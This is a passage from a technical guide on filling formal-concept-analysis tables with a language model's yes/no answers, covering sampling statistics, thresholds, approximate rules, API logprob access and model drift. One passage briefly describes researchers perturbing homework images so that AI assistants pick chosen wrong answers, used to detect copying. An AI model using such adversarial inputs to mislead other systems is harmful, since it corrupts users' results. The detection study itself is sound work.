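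A majority vote over several answers reduces cell errors by an amount that depends on how far the yes-probability is from 0.5. The next table gives the chance that the vote puts the cell on the wrong side of the threshold, counting only replies that mean yes or no.

| Yes-probability | 1 answer | 5 answers | 25 answers | 101 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
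| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.003 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.009 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

With 25 answers per cell, the false rule appears in about 15% of the tables, nearly always because of the penguin. Each true rule holds in more than 99% of the tables.

Estimating the probability itself takes more calls than choosing between a cross and a blank. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), to either side of a yes-frequency. For a value near 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, this gives

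n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

An interface that returns the probability gives the same information in one call per cell, so the 16 animal cells need 16 calls instead of 6,160.

The normal approximation behind this formula works poorly for small samples and for frequencies near 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its one-sided 95% lower limit is the probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, use this method to study how to detect students who copy answers from AI assistants. They ask an assistant each question 30 times and list the number of matching answers needed to establish various lower limits. The last column below applies their counts to the penguin, whose probability of "no" is 0.60.

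| Usable answers | "No" answers needed to show a probability of at least 0.5 | Chance that the penguin's cell reaches this |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% |
| 30 | 20 | 29% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% |
| 300 | 165 | 97% |

So 20 answers will usually be too few to decide the penguin's cell. If eight of them are "yes", the two-sided 95% interval for the probability of "yes" is 0.19 to 0.64.

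Braun and colleagues add that the calls must be independent and that the model and its settings must stay the same. They also say researchers can't keep checking an ordinary interval and stop sampling as soon as it looks decisive, because the stated 95% confidence would then be too high. Each limit covers only one cell. To be 95% sure of all 16 limits together, a researcher can allow each an error probability of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which takes more answers.

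The researcher can enter cells that remain undecided as question marks. Felde and Stumme distinguish the attributes an object certainly has from those it possibly has. A rule is satisfiable if every object that certainly has the "if" part possibly has the "then" part. With a question mark in the penguin's "flies" cell, "wings implies flies" is satisfiable but unproven. The other two rules hold whether that cell turns out to be yes or no, so the researcher can report them without making more calls about the penguin.

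### Recovering a ranking from a few samples

Far fewer samples may be enough to rank values from low to high. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested this with OLMo-7B, an open model whose true probabilities they could look up. They wanted to find out whether one model derives from another by checking how probable it finds the other's training text. Some interfaces return only text, so for each of three million passages they gave the model the first 16 tokens, sampled the next token up to 16 times, and counted how often the sample matched the real token.

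| Samples per passage | Rank correlation with the true logprobs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.92 |

One sample does surprisingly well for an estimate that can only be 0 or 1, probably because the next tokens of ordinary text range from nearly certain to nearly impossible. Even a crude estimate separates many of them. Yes-or-no answers about animals may be harder to rank. If most of a model's probabilities are above 0.99 or below 0.01, 16 samples will leave most cells tied at 16 or 0 yes answers.

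Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of a model's origin also tolerates errors better than a lattice does. It needed only a weak overall trend, and errors in single passages largely average out over three million passages. The test already gave strong evidence with one sample per passage, and the evidence was slightly stronger with four samples than with 16. In a lattice, errors don't average out across objects, so an error about the trout doesn't offset one about the penguin.

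### Errors that more samples don't remove

More samples reduce only random error. A wording bias changes the yes-probability itself, so it affects both readouts. Suppose a new wording of the "flies" question adds 0.6 to the log-odds of "yes" for every animal. The penguin's yes-probability rises from 0.40 to 0.55, so the probability readout now wrongly gives a cross. A majority vote gives the same wrong cross 69% of the time with 25 answers and 98% of the time with 385.

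Systematic errors also tend to occur together. In the table with four flightless winged animals, independent errors almost never removed all four counterexamples. But if one wording biases the whole column toward "yes", it can give the penguin, the ostrich, the emu and the kiwi false crosses all at once. Adding more flightless birds to the table protects against random error but does little against a shared bias.

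Comparing the answers to two wordings of the prompt can reveal this, but repeating the same prompt can't. If the answers differ for many animals in one column and few in the others, the likely cause is the question about that attribute.

### Sweeping the threshold

Xiong and Staab chose a single threshold by comparing their results with correct tables. A researcher without such tables can try a range of thresholds and see which concepts persist. The next table shows this for the invented yes-probabilities. A cell gets a cross if its value is above the threshold.

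| Threshold | Difference from the correct table | Concepts | "Wings implies flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | penguin gains "flies", bat gains "swims" | 8 | holds |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | penguin gains "flies" | 6 | holds |
| 0.40 to 0.85 | none | 9 | fails |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | penguin loses "has wings" | 6 | holds |

A stricter threshold isn't always safer. Just above 0.85, the penguin loses its wings, which removes the only counterexample, and the false rule returns.

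The concept of the penguin and the trout, which lay eggs and swim, exists at every threshold from 0.10 to 0.90. The concept of the eagle and the penguin, which have wings and lay eggs, exists only from 0.40 to 0.85. The false concept of the eagle, the penguin and the bat, which says that all three have wings and fly, exists from 0.10 to 0.40. A researcher could report the length of this range for each concept instead of justifying a single threshold. A long range shows that a concept doesn't depend on small changes in the threshold, but it doesn't show that the concept is true, because a strong bias in one column can give a false concept a long range too.

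Yes-frequencies allow the same sweep in steps of 1/n, where n is the number of answers per cell. Five answers give steps of 0.2, and 20 give steps of 0.05. The frequencies are also noisy. With 20 answers, the penguin's value has a standard error of 0.11, so a concept that persists over a range of only 0.1 may appear only by chance.

### Fuzzy tables and approximate rules

Fuzzy formal concept analysis avoids the threshold by keeping the grades. An animal can then belong to a concept to a degree, and a rule can be true to a degree. One standard formula, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, gives "a implies b" the degree

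min(1, 1 − a + b)

The degree of a rule is its lowest value across all objects. For "wings implies flies", the value is 1 − 0.85 + 0.40 = 0.55 for the penguin and at least 0.99 for every other animal, so the rule is true to degree 0.55. "Flies implies wings" has a degree of 0.96, and "swims implies lays eggs" has a degree of 0.85.

Small errors now have small effects. When the biased wording raises the penguin's value for flying from 0.40 to 0.55, the false rule rises from 0.55 to 0.70 instead of switching from invalid to valid. A large error is still serious, because a rule's value is the lowest it gets for any animal. In a table of hundreds of animals, a true rule can fall almost to 0 if the model gives a single flying animal a 0 for wings. The calculation also treats yes-probabilities as degrees of truth, the same questionable step as in Belohlavek and Vychodil's graded tables.

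Another option is to keep the crosses but allow exceptions to the rules. The confidence of a rule is the share of objects with the "if" part that also have the "then" part:

confidence(A → B) = (objects with A and B) / (objects with A)

In the correct animal table, "wings implies flies" has a confidence of 2/3, and the false cross raises it to 1. In a large table, one wrong cell changes a rule's confidence much less. If the model misses wings for one of 100 flying animals, the confidence of "flies implies wings" drops from 1 to 0.99, and a researcher who accepts rules with a confidence of at least 0.95 still keeps the rule.

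That tolerance also hides real exceptions. If a table has 100 winged animals and three of them can't fly, "wings implies flies" has a confidence of 0.97 and passes the same test. The confidence value doesn't show whether the three exceptions are errors or real flightless animals, such as penguins. Each approximate rule usually has few exceptions, so it is worth listing them and checking those cells again. *Exploring noisy contexts with probabilistic formal concepts* (Vityaev and Martinovich, 2017) applies probability to the concepts themselves.

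### Stability

Researchers also use a measure called stability to select concepts from large lattices. Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2016), in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*, define it as the share of all subsets of a concept's objects that have exactly the concept's attributes in common:

stability(A, B) = (number of subsets C of A with C′ = B) / 2^|A|

The set of the penguin and the trout has four subsets. The pair shares two attributes, laying eggs and swimming, and the trout alone has only those two. The penguin alone also has wings, and the empty set counts as having all four attributes. Two of the four subsets therefore have the same attributes as the pair, so the stability is 2/4, or 0.50.

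*On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015) explains that a stable concept survives the removal of many combinations of objects, so it is more likely to reflect a real pattern than an accident of the dataset. The paper warns that unstable concepts can also contain important information. Kuznetsov and Makhalova report that interesting concepts with few objects often have low stability, which is a drawback for a researcher looking for exceptions.

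Stability, though, measures how much a concept depends on the choice of objects, not whether the cells are correct. In the correct table, the concept of the three winged animals has a stability of 0.25. After the false cross, it is replaced by a concept in which all three have wings and fly, with a stability of 0.50. The false concept scores higher because the error removed a difference between the animals.

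Δ, which Kuznetsov and Makhalova use to bound stability because exact stability is hard to compute in large tables, is more informative about cell errors. It is the smallest number of objects a concept loses when we move to a concept directly below it. This is also the smallest number of false crosses that would give all the concept's objects one more attribute. For the three winged animals, Δ is 1, because only the penguin lacks flying. If the table had ten flightless birds, and every other attribute that the winged animals don't all share were also missing from at least ten of them, Δ would be 10. Δ doesn't measure protection against missing crosses, since one missing cross is enough to remove an animal from a concept. It is also a poor guide to the effects of shared bias, which can add false crosses to ten cells at once.

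### Exploring rules with a language model

So far, the researcher has filled the whole table before deriving any rules. In attribute exploration, the table is built up while a program proposes rules and an expert judges them. For each "if" part, the program proposes the largest "then" part that fits the examples so far. An expert who rejects a rule adds a counterexample to the table, with all its attributes. The program stops when every possible rule either follows from the accepted ones or has a counterexample.

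Suppose the table contains the eagle, the bat and the trout. Both winged animals fly, so the program can ask whether wings imply flying. An expert who knows that penguins don't fly adds the penguin as a counterexample, but one who thinks they do, and can't think of another flightless bird such as the ostrich, accepts the rule. The mistake then limits later questions, because the program doesn't ask about anything that follows from an accepted rule. The basic method assumes an expert who knows everything about the domain, as Felde and Stumme point out, and language models don't meet that condition.

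*Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* tests the method on rare diseases that cause ataxia, a loss of coordination. The reference table covers 122 diseases and 160 symptoms and other medical findings. Its 1,398 crosses come from expert-curated records and fill about 7% of the cells. The models didn't have access to those records. For each question, a search program gave them passages from short disease descriptions. They answered yes or no at temperature 0, and unclear evidence counted as "no".

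Three small open models each explored for 20 rounds, starting from a table with ten common findings and no diseases. Diseases entered the table as counterexamples, and the program added new findings after each round. The researchers then ran three ablations, experiments that change or remove part of the system. In the first, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o explored without the disease descriptions. In the second, GPT-4o-mini judged every cell of the tables the small models had built, and in the third it judged all 19,520 cells of the full table.

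| Setup | Model that judged the cells | Diseases × findings | Relation F1 | Implication F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploration | Gemma 2 2B | 18 × 46 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| exploration | Llama 3.2 3B | 44 × 68 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| exploration | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36 × 36 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| no descriptions | GPT-4o-mini | 15 × 30 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| no descriptions | GPT-4o | 27 × 69 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Gemma's table, judged again | GPT-4o-mini | 18 × 46 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
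| Llama's table, judged again | GPT-4o-mini | 44 × 68 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Qwen's table, judged again | GPT-4o-mini | 36 × 36 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| full table | GPT-4o-mini | 122 × 160 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Relation F1 compares the models' crosses with those in the reference table. The scores are low partly because a short description often leaves out findings that the curated records include, but the models also added many false crosses. Gemma found 87% of the true crosses in its table, yet only 18% of its crosses were right, even though unclear evidence was supposed to count as "no".

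Implication F1 compares the model's rules with those of the reference table. Its precision is the share of the model's rules that hold for every disease in the reference table. Its recall is the share of the reference table's basic rules that follow from the model's rules. In the three explorations, implication F1 was lower than relation F1. The researchers explain this by noting that one wrong cell can affect several rules, and the animal table shows that this happens. But the gap between the two scores doesn't measure this effect, because they count different things. In the full table, implication F1 was higher than relation F1. Only 22% of GPT-4o-mini's crosses were right there, compared with 91% of its rules.

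One likely reason for the 91% is that a rule counts as correct when no disease in the reference table meets its "if" part. "Flies and swims implies lays eggs" is true of the four animals only because none of them both flies and swims. GPT-4o-mini put in roughly 3,400 crosses, more than twice as many as the reference table has, so it probably combined findings that never occur together in the reference table. Rules about those combinations would count as correct but be uninformative.

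The exploration scores also depend on few rules. Qwen accepted 263 rules, but the reference table contained all the findings used in only 11 of them, so Qwen's precision of 0.27 apparently means that three of those 11 were correct. Starting from 20 findings instead of ten raised the number of rules that could be scored to 67 and Qwen's implication F1 to 0.41, but lowered its relation F1 to 0.42. For Llama, having GPT-4o-mini judge the cells again lowered relation F1 and slightly raised implication F1. To measure how errors multiply, researchers would need to keep the diseases and findings fixed, change a known share of the cells in a correct table, and count how many rules appear or disappear.

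The system also recorded cases in which a disease in the table contradicted an accepted rule. In the runs with 20 starting findings, there were 57 contradictions for Gemma, 132 for Llama and 105 for Qwen, but only 6, 0 and 8 corrections to cells. The system never withdrew an accepted rule, so the final list may still contain rules that the table contradicts. A human expert can use the log to see where to look.

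Felde and Stumme handle contradictions differently, by looking for the rules that all the experts share. They argue that when experts disagree and nobody knows who is right, merging their answers into one table loses information and introduces artefacts. A researcher could treat two wordings or two readouts as two experts and stack their tables, so that each animal has two rows. A rule holds in the stacked table only if it holds in both originals. If the probability readout leaves the penguin's "flies" cell blank and greedy decoding fills it, "flies implies wings" and "swims implies lays eggs" still hold, but "wings implies flies" doesn't. This approach suits disagreements between wordings better than disagreements between random samples of one prompt. With random samples, a single unlucky answer would be enough to eliminate a true rule, and a majority vote makes better use of the data.

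## What can be done when an API limits access

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can look up the probability of any token. But many of the best-known models run only on their developers' servers, and researchers reach them through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns only what the provider allows. Some APIs return only text, so researchers who rely on them can't use several of the readouts and corrections described so far.

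### Levels of access

| What the researcher gets | Possible readouts | Possible corrections for bias |
|---|---|---|
| full distribution (open weights) | yes-probability over all spellings, cloze and sentence probabilities, embeddings | all |
| logprobs of the few most probable tokens | yes-probability, exact or within bounds | reversed questions; contextual calibration, batch calibration and RBCorr if both answers are listed |
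| text only | greedy answer, yes-frequency | reversed questions, swapped order, free-text answers, a different threshold |
| text after hidden reasoning | yes-frequency over many calls | same as for text only |

Sentence probabilities require the logprobs of words that the researcher supplies, and a short list of likely next tokens often leaves these out.

When the API hides the model's reasoning, the researcher can't read the text that leads to the answer, and each call counts as one sampled answer. The experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues suggests that logprobs for the final answer would add little. If the API also fixes the temperature, the yes-frequency describes the model only at that setting.

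### Where logprobs were available

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested how many endpoints return logprobs on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. In late 2025 it listed 813 endpoints, each one model served by one provider. They sent every endpoint the prompt "x", asked for a single token and got a valid reply from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 endpoints returned them, or 23% of the 710. Among these, Fireworks AI and Azure endpoints returned five logprobs, xAI eight and the other providers 20.

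These endpoints included all of xAI's available models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and several families of open models. But open weights don't guarantee logprobs, because each host decides what to return. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used OpenRouter between June and October 2025. They got logprobs for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, among others. They couldn't get them for Claude Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud, four Mistral models hosted by Mistral, or Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from any host they tried. In 2026, Braun and colleagues got first-token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano.

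Some models that reason before answering also returned logprobs in 2025, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which Chauvin and colleagues tracked. The first token of such a model's output may belong to the reasoning, so a researcher has to check which token the logprobs describe.

Access can change without notice. Hu and Levy noted a withdrawal of logprobs in 2023. Within an hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Providers also have a reason to restrict logprobs, since researchers have used them to work out proprietary details such as the size of a model's internal layers. It's therefore worth repeating the two-request test on the exact model and host before planning a table.

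### When an answer is missing from the list

A short list of the most probable tokens may leave out one of the spellings of "yes" or "no". The missing token's probability can't be higher than that of the least probable token on the list, or higher than the total probability of all unlisted tokens.

In the invented penguin example, openings other than "yes" and "no" received 0.25 of the probability. If "They" accounts for 0.15 of that 0.25 and "Actually" for 0.04, then the lower-case "yes", with a probability of 0.02, is the sixth most probable token.

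| Values returned | Tokens listed | Unlisted probability | Possible yes-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes 0.28, No 0.25, no 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| 5 | also They 0.15, Actually 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.38 to 0.42 |
| 8 | also yes 0.02 and two others | under 0.06 | 0.40 |

With three values, the missing "yes" could have a probability of up to 0.20, which is enough to put the penguin's "flies" cell above the threshold. With five, it can have at most 0.04, so the cell stays blank.

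If several spellings are missing, each can have a probability no higher than the smallest listed value, and together they can have no more than the unlisted total. At a threshold of 0.5, a cell is settled whenever the leading answer's margin on the list is larger than the unlisted probability. Here "No" leads by 0.17, which is more than 0.08 but less than 0.27.

Missing answers are most common in cells where the model is nearly certain. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.97 for "Can a trout fly?", the smallest probability the API lists is 0.001, and the only missing spelling is "Yes". The probability of yes is then at most about 0.001, so the researcher can safely count the answer as "No". But the researcher can't rank this cell against other near-certain cells with missing answers, or apply corrections that average logprobs, because the logprob for "Yes" is missing.

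Papers treat missing tokens differently because their purposes differ. Braun and colleagues set the missing probabilities to zero, which gives a conservative lower bound on the probability of an answer. Chauvin and colleagues give each missing token the smallest logprob on the list, which is an upper limit. Neither rule is conservative for a yes-probability, because it is a ratio. If only "no" is missing, setting it to zero raises the yes-probability to 1. Before entering a cross, a cautious researcher should set missing forms of "yes" to zero and missing forms of "no" to their upper limit, and do the opposite before accepting a blank. If the two results fall on different sides of the threshold, the listed probabilities aren't enough to decide between a cross and a blank.

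Braun and colleagues point out that the lower bound is valid only if the API reports the original probabilities. They recommend counting written answers instead if the API rescales the listed values to add up to 1, because rescaling hides the unlisted probability. Five listed values that add up to exactly 1, even after an open-ended prompt, are a sign of rescaling.

### Variation between identical calls

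Identical requests can return different probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average. Temperature can't explain this, because the model computes the logprobs before the program draws a token. One cause is that providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different hardware.

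Braun and colleagues studied this variation in five OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. They made 30 identical calls and measured how far the average of fewer calls was from the average of all 30, using errors of 0.05 and 0.02 as reference points. They describe the result as a diagnostic for those endpoints, so it can't replace a test on the endpoint used to fill the table. An error of 0.05 could move a cell at 0.47 across the threshold, but not the penguin's 0.40.

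They also give a formal 95% lower limit for a probability averaged over K calls:

lower limit = average − √(ln(1/0.05) / 2K)

For 30 calls, this subtracts 0.22. Even if every call returned a probability close to 1, the lower limit would be only 0.78, whereas 30 matching written answers out of 30 give 0.905. The limit is this low because the formula allows for values that vary anywhere between 0 and 1, and returned probabilities normally vary much less. For most tables, it's enough to call each borderline cell about five times, average the values and check their spread.

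### Repeated sampling

If an API returns no logprobs, researchers usually sample several answers instead. Samway and colleagues asked models to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they endorsed actions that limit human rights, using 144 scenarios in eight languages. Where logprobs were available, they normalised the probabilities of the five digits. Otherwise, they sampled ten replies at temperature 1 and used the share of replies that gave each rating.

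Ten replies estimate a distribution only roughly. An option with a probability of 0.05 doesn't appear in any of them about 60% of the time. This sampling error matters little for an average over 144 scenarios, but it can change a single cell. With ten usable replies about the penguin, "yes" is the majority answer 17% of the time and ties another 20%.

Mixing the two methods also complicates comparisons between models. Samway and colleagues compared each model's ratings with its free-text answers, including those of Qwen3 235B and Mistral Large 2, which had returned no logprobs. A difference between a sampled model and one with known probabilities may partly reflect sampling noise. Comparisons of several models' lattices should use the same readout for every model, even if that means sampling from models that return logprobs.

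### Asking for a percentage

Another substitute is to ask the model to state a probability, as in "How likely is it that a penguin can fly? Answer with a percentage." This is called a verbalised probability, and it requires only text output and a single API call.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used this method to compare models' answers with those of World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries. Their prompts included five examples and asked for a percentage for each answer option. They chose the method because token probabilities can be miscalibrated and aren't always available. They cite a comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which written distributions did better than token probabilities or a sequence of sampled answers. GPT-5 had an average alignment score of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. On a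 question with two answers, that score would mean an error of 14 percentage points.

This is evidence that models can describe how a population would answer, but not that the numbers describe how the model itself would answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the distribution a model writes out and the answers it gives. They asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. Asked for one destination at temperature 0.2, the model chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 calls. At temperature 1, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the rest. When it wrote out a full distribution, it spread the probability over about 35 airports.

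Huang and colleagues interpret the single choices as the model's best guess and the written distribution as its beliefs about all the destinations. They prefer the written version because it contains more structure, but they had no travel data, so they couldn't check whether the extra structure is accurate. Their result shows that a written distribution is a poor estimate of what the model would answer if asked for one destination.

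Katz prefers token probabilities because they come directly from the model's distribution, while a written percentage also depends on how well the model's written output reflects its uncertainty. He cites research by Miao Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence often differed from the underlying probabilities.

A model with a yes-probability of 0.40 for the penguin might write "0%" when asked for a percentage. That is the better value for a table about animals, but it would be misleading in a table of how the model answers yes-or-no questions, because the model often answers "yes". Written percentages are therefore reasonable estimates of the truth if the researcher checks them against labelled cells. They can replace yes-probabilities only if they match the yes-frequencies on a sample of cells.

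### Using an open model as a stand-in

A researcher who can't get probabilities from a closed model might take them from an open one. The resulting table describes the open model's categories, which may differ from the closed model's.

Huang and colleagues compared nine open models on the airport task. The Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters had the same most likely destination for only 6 of 20 traveller profiles, and the 8- and 70-billion versions had the same one for 1. Changing the model's size usually changed the distribution more than changing the traveller's age, education or departure airport did, although the gap between the two largest models was about as big as the largest of these effects. Distributions also differed by model size within the Qwen and Mistral families.

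These questions were about preferences and had no correct answers. Capable models will agree much more often on whether eagles have wings. They will probably disagree most on borderline cells, where a researcher most needs the probability.

A better use for open models is to design the questions, which are then put to the closed model itself. Braun and colleagues did this with homework exercises. They altered the images slightly to make AI assistants choose particular wrong answers, and tuned the alterations on six open models. In one development run, all six gave the intended wrong answer for 70% of the samples. The closed assistants gave it in only 2 to 8% of cases on average, depending on the set of questions. Such alterations exploit details of the models they are tuned on, so this is a harsh test of similarity. Braun and colleagues measured each closed assistant with repeated calls instead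 of assuming that the open models' probabilities would carry over. Someone building a table can likewise use an open model to find confusing questions and test the parsing program, then fill the cells from the closed model.

If a model has open weights but its host withholds logprobs, the researcher can download the model and run it. The results may differ slightly from those of the hosted version. Samway and colleagues, for example, used several hosts that served models in a compressed 8-bit format.

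### Spending a fixed number of calls

With a text-only API, taking the same number of samples for every cell wastes calls on easy questions. It's better to sample every cell a few times and then concentrate on cells that are close to the threshold or that decide a rule.

Suppose a researcher can make 600 API calls for the four-animal table, and every reply is a usable "yes" or "no". The first pass collects five answers per cell, which takes 80 calls. This table shows invented counts of "yes" answers for each cell.

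| | has wings | flies | lays eggs | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| penguin | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| bat | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| trout | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the provisional table wrongly marks the penguin as flying. The table therefore has three basic rules: "wings implies flies", "flies implies wings" and "swims implies lays eggs".

The next step is to reverse each cell in turn and see whether one of these rules breaks. This happens for 11 of the 16 cells, including the bat's "swims" cell. Reversing any of the other five could add rules but wouldn't break these three. For example, whether the eagle swims doesn't affect them, because it lays eggs anyway. All four cells with mixed answers are among the 11, so the second pass covers those 11 cells, with 20 new answers each.

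| | has wings | flies | lays eggs | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | 20 | 20 | | |
| penguin | 17 | 8 | 19 | |
| bat | 19 | 19 | | 3 |
| trout | 0 | 0 | 18 | |

The results of one pass decide what happens in the next, so the researcher follows the advice of Braun and colleagues to fix the batches in advance and divide the permitted error among them. The total error allowed for the cells in the second and third passes is 5%, half for each pass. Dividing the second pass's 2.5% among its 11 cells requires at least 17 matching answers out of 20 in each cell. Every cell reaches this except the penguin's "flies" cell, where only 12 answers are "no".

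The researcher uses all of the remaining 300 calls on that cell. Settling it with an error of at most 2.5% takes at least 168 matching answers. The penguin's probability of "no" is 0.60, so the chance of getting that many is 93%. If the 600 calls had been divided equally, each cell would have had 37 answers. The same standard would have required 25 of them to match, and the chance of that is only about 22%. If the third pass yields 178 "no" answers, the cell becomes blank, "wings implies flies" fails and the table has its nine concepts again.

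Each pass uses only its own answers. Braun and colleagues likewise choose questions with one set of calls and leave those calls out of their final measurements, because a cell can enter the next round by luck. The five cells that were not in the second pass have only five answers each, so the researcher should report their results as less certain.

Half of each batch can use the reversed question to check for response bias. For the penguin, averaging the two wordings would also move the value further from the threshold, making it easier to tell which side of it the cell falls on.

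In a table with thousands of cells, most rules have many supporting objects and few exceptions. The first cells to check are therefore those that produce a rule's only counterexample, and the blanks that make an otherwise universal rule fail. If the API returns logprobs, the first pass takes one call per cell. Later passes are needed only for cells whose value could fall on either side of the threshold, given the bounds from a truncated list or the variation between calls.

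### Model changes during a long run

A large table can take days or weeks to fill, and the provider may alter the model in the meantime. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a run of 30 days has about a 7% chance of including one. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks AI to zero across the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

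The count of 37 suspected changes includes only large, sudden shifts, so it may leave out smaller ones. The providers didn't confirm any of them. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with open weights, so a familiar model name doesn't guarantee a stable version.

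Their method is cheap enough to run alongside any table built from an API that returns logprobs. The program sends "x", requests one token, and averages each listed token's logprob over several calls. It then compares the averages from two periods and tests whether they differ more than they would if the calls were regrouped at random. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, it detected changes slightly better than a test with 100 algebra questions. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

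The tokens returned by an endpoint at the provider Chutes changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer. This would have been especially troublesome for a probability readout, because a program that looks up "Yes" by its exact spelling could have missed the answer.

With a text-only API, the researcher can repeat a fixed set of control questions throughout the run to detect changes in the model. Borderline cells make the best controls because a small change in the model is more likely to alter their answers than the answer to a clear question, such as whether eagles have wings. The program should also ask about the cells in random order. If it works column by column and the model changes between "has wings" and "swims", the two columns describe different models, and the rules connecting them may not hold for either one.

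Braun and colleagues define an endpoint by its exact model version, prompt, decoding settings, tokenizer behaviour, input processing and other API settings, and they repeat their measurements whenever one of these changes. For an object-attribute table, the researcher should save all of this along with the host, the numerical precision if known, and the time of every call. The raw replies and complete logprob lists are also worth keeping, because the researcher can then correct a parsing rule or add a missing spelling without again querying a model that may have changed.
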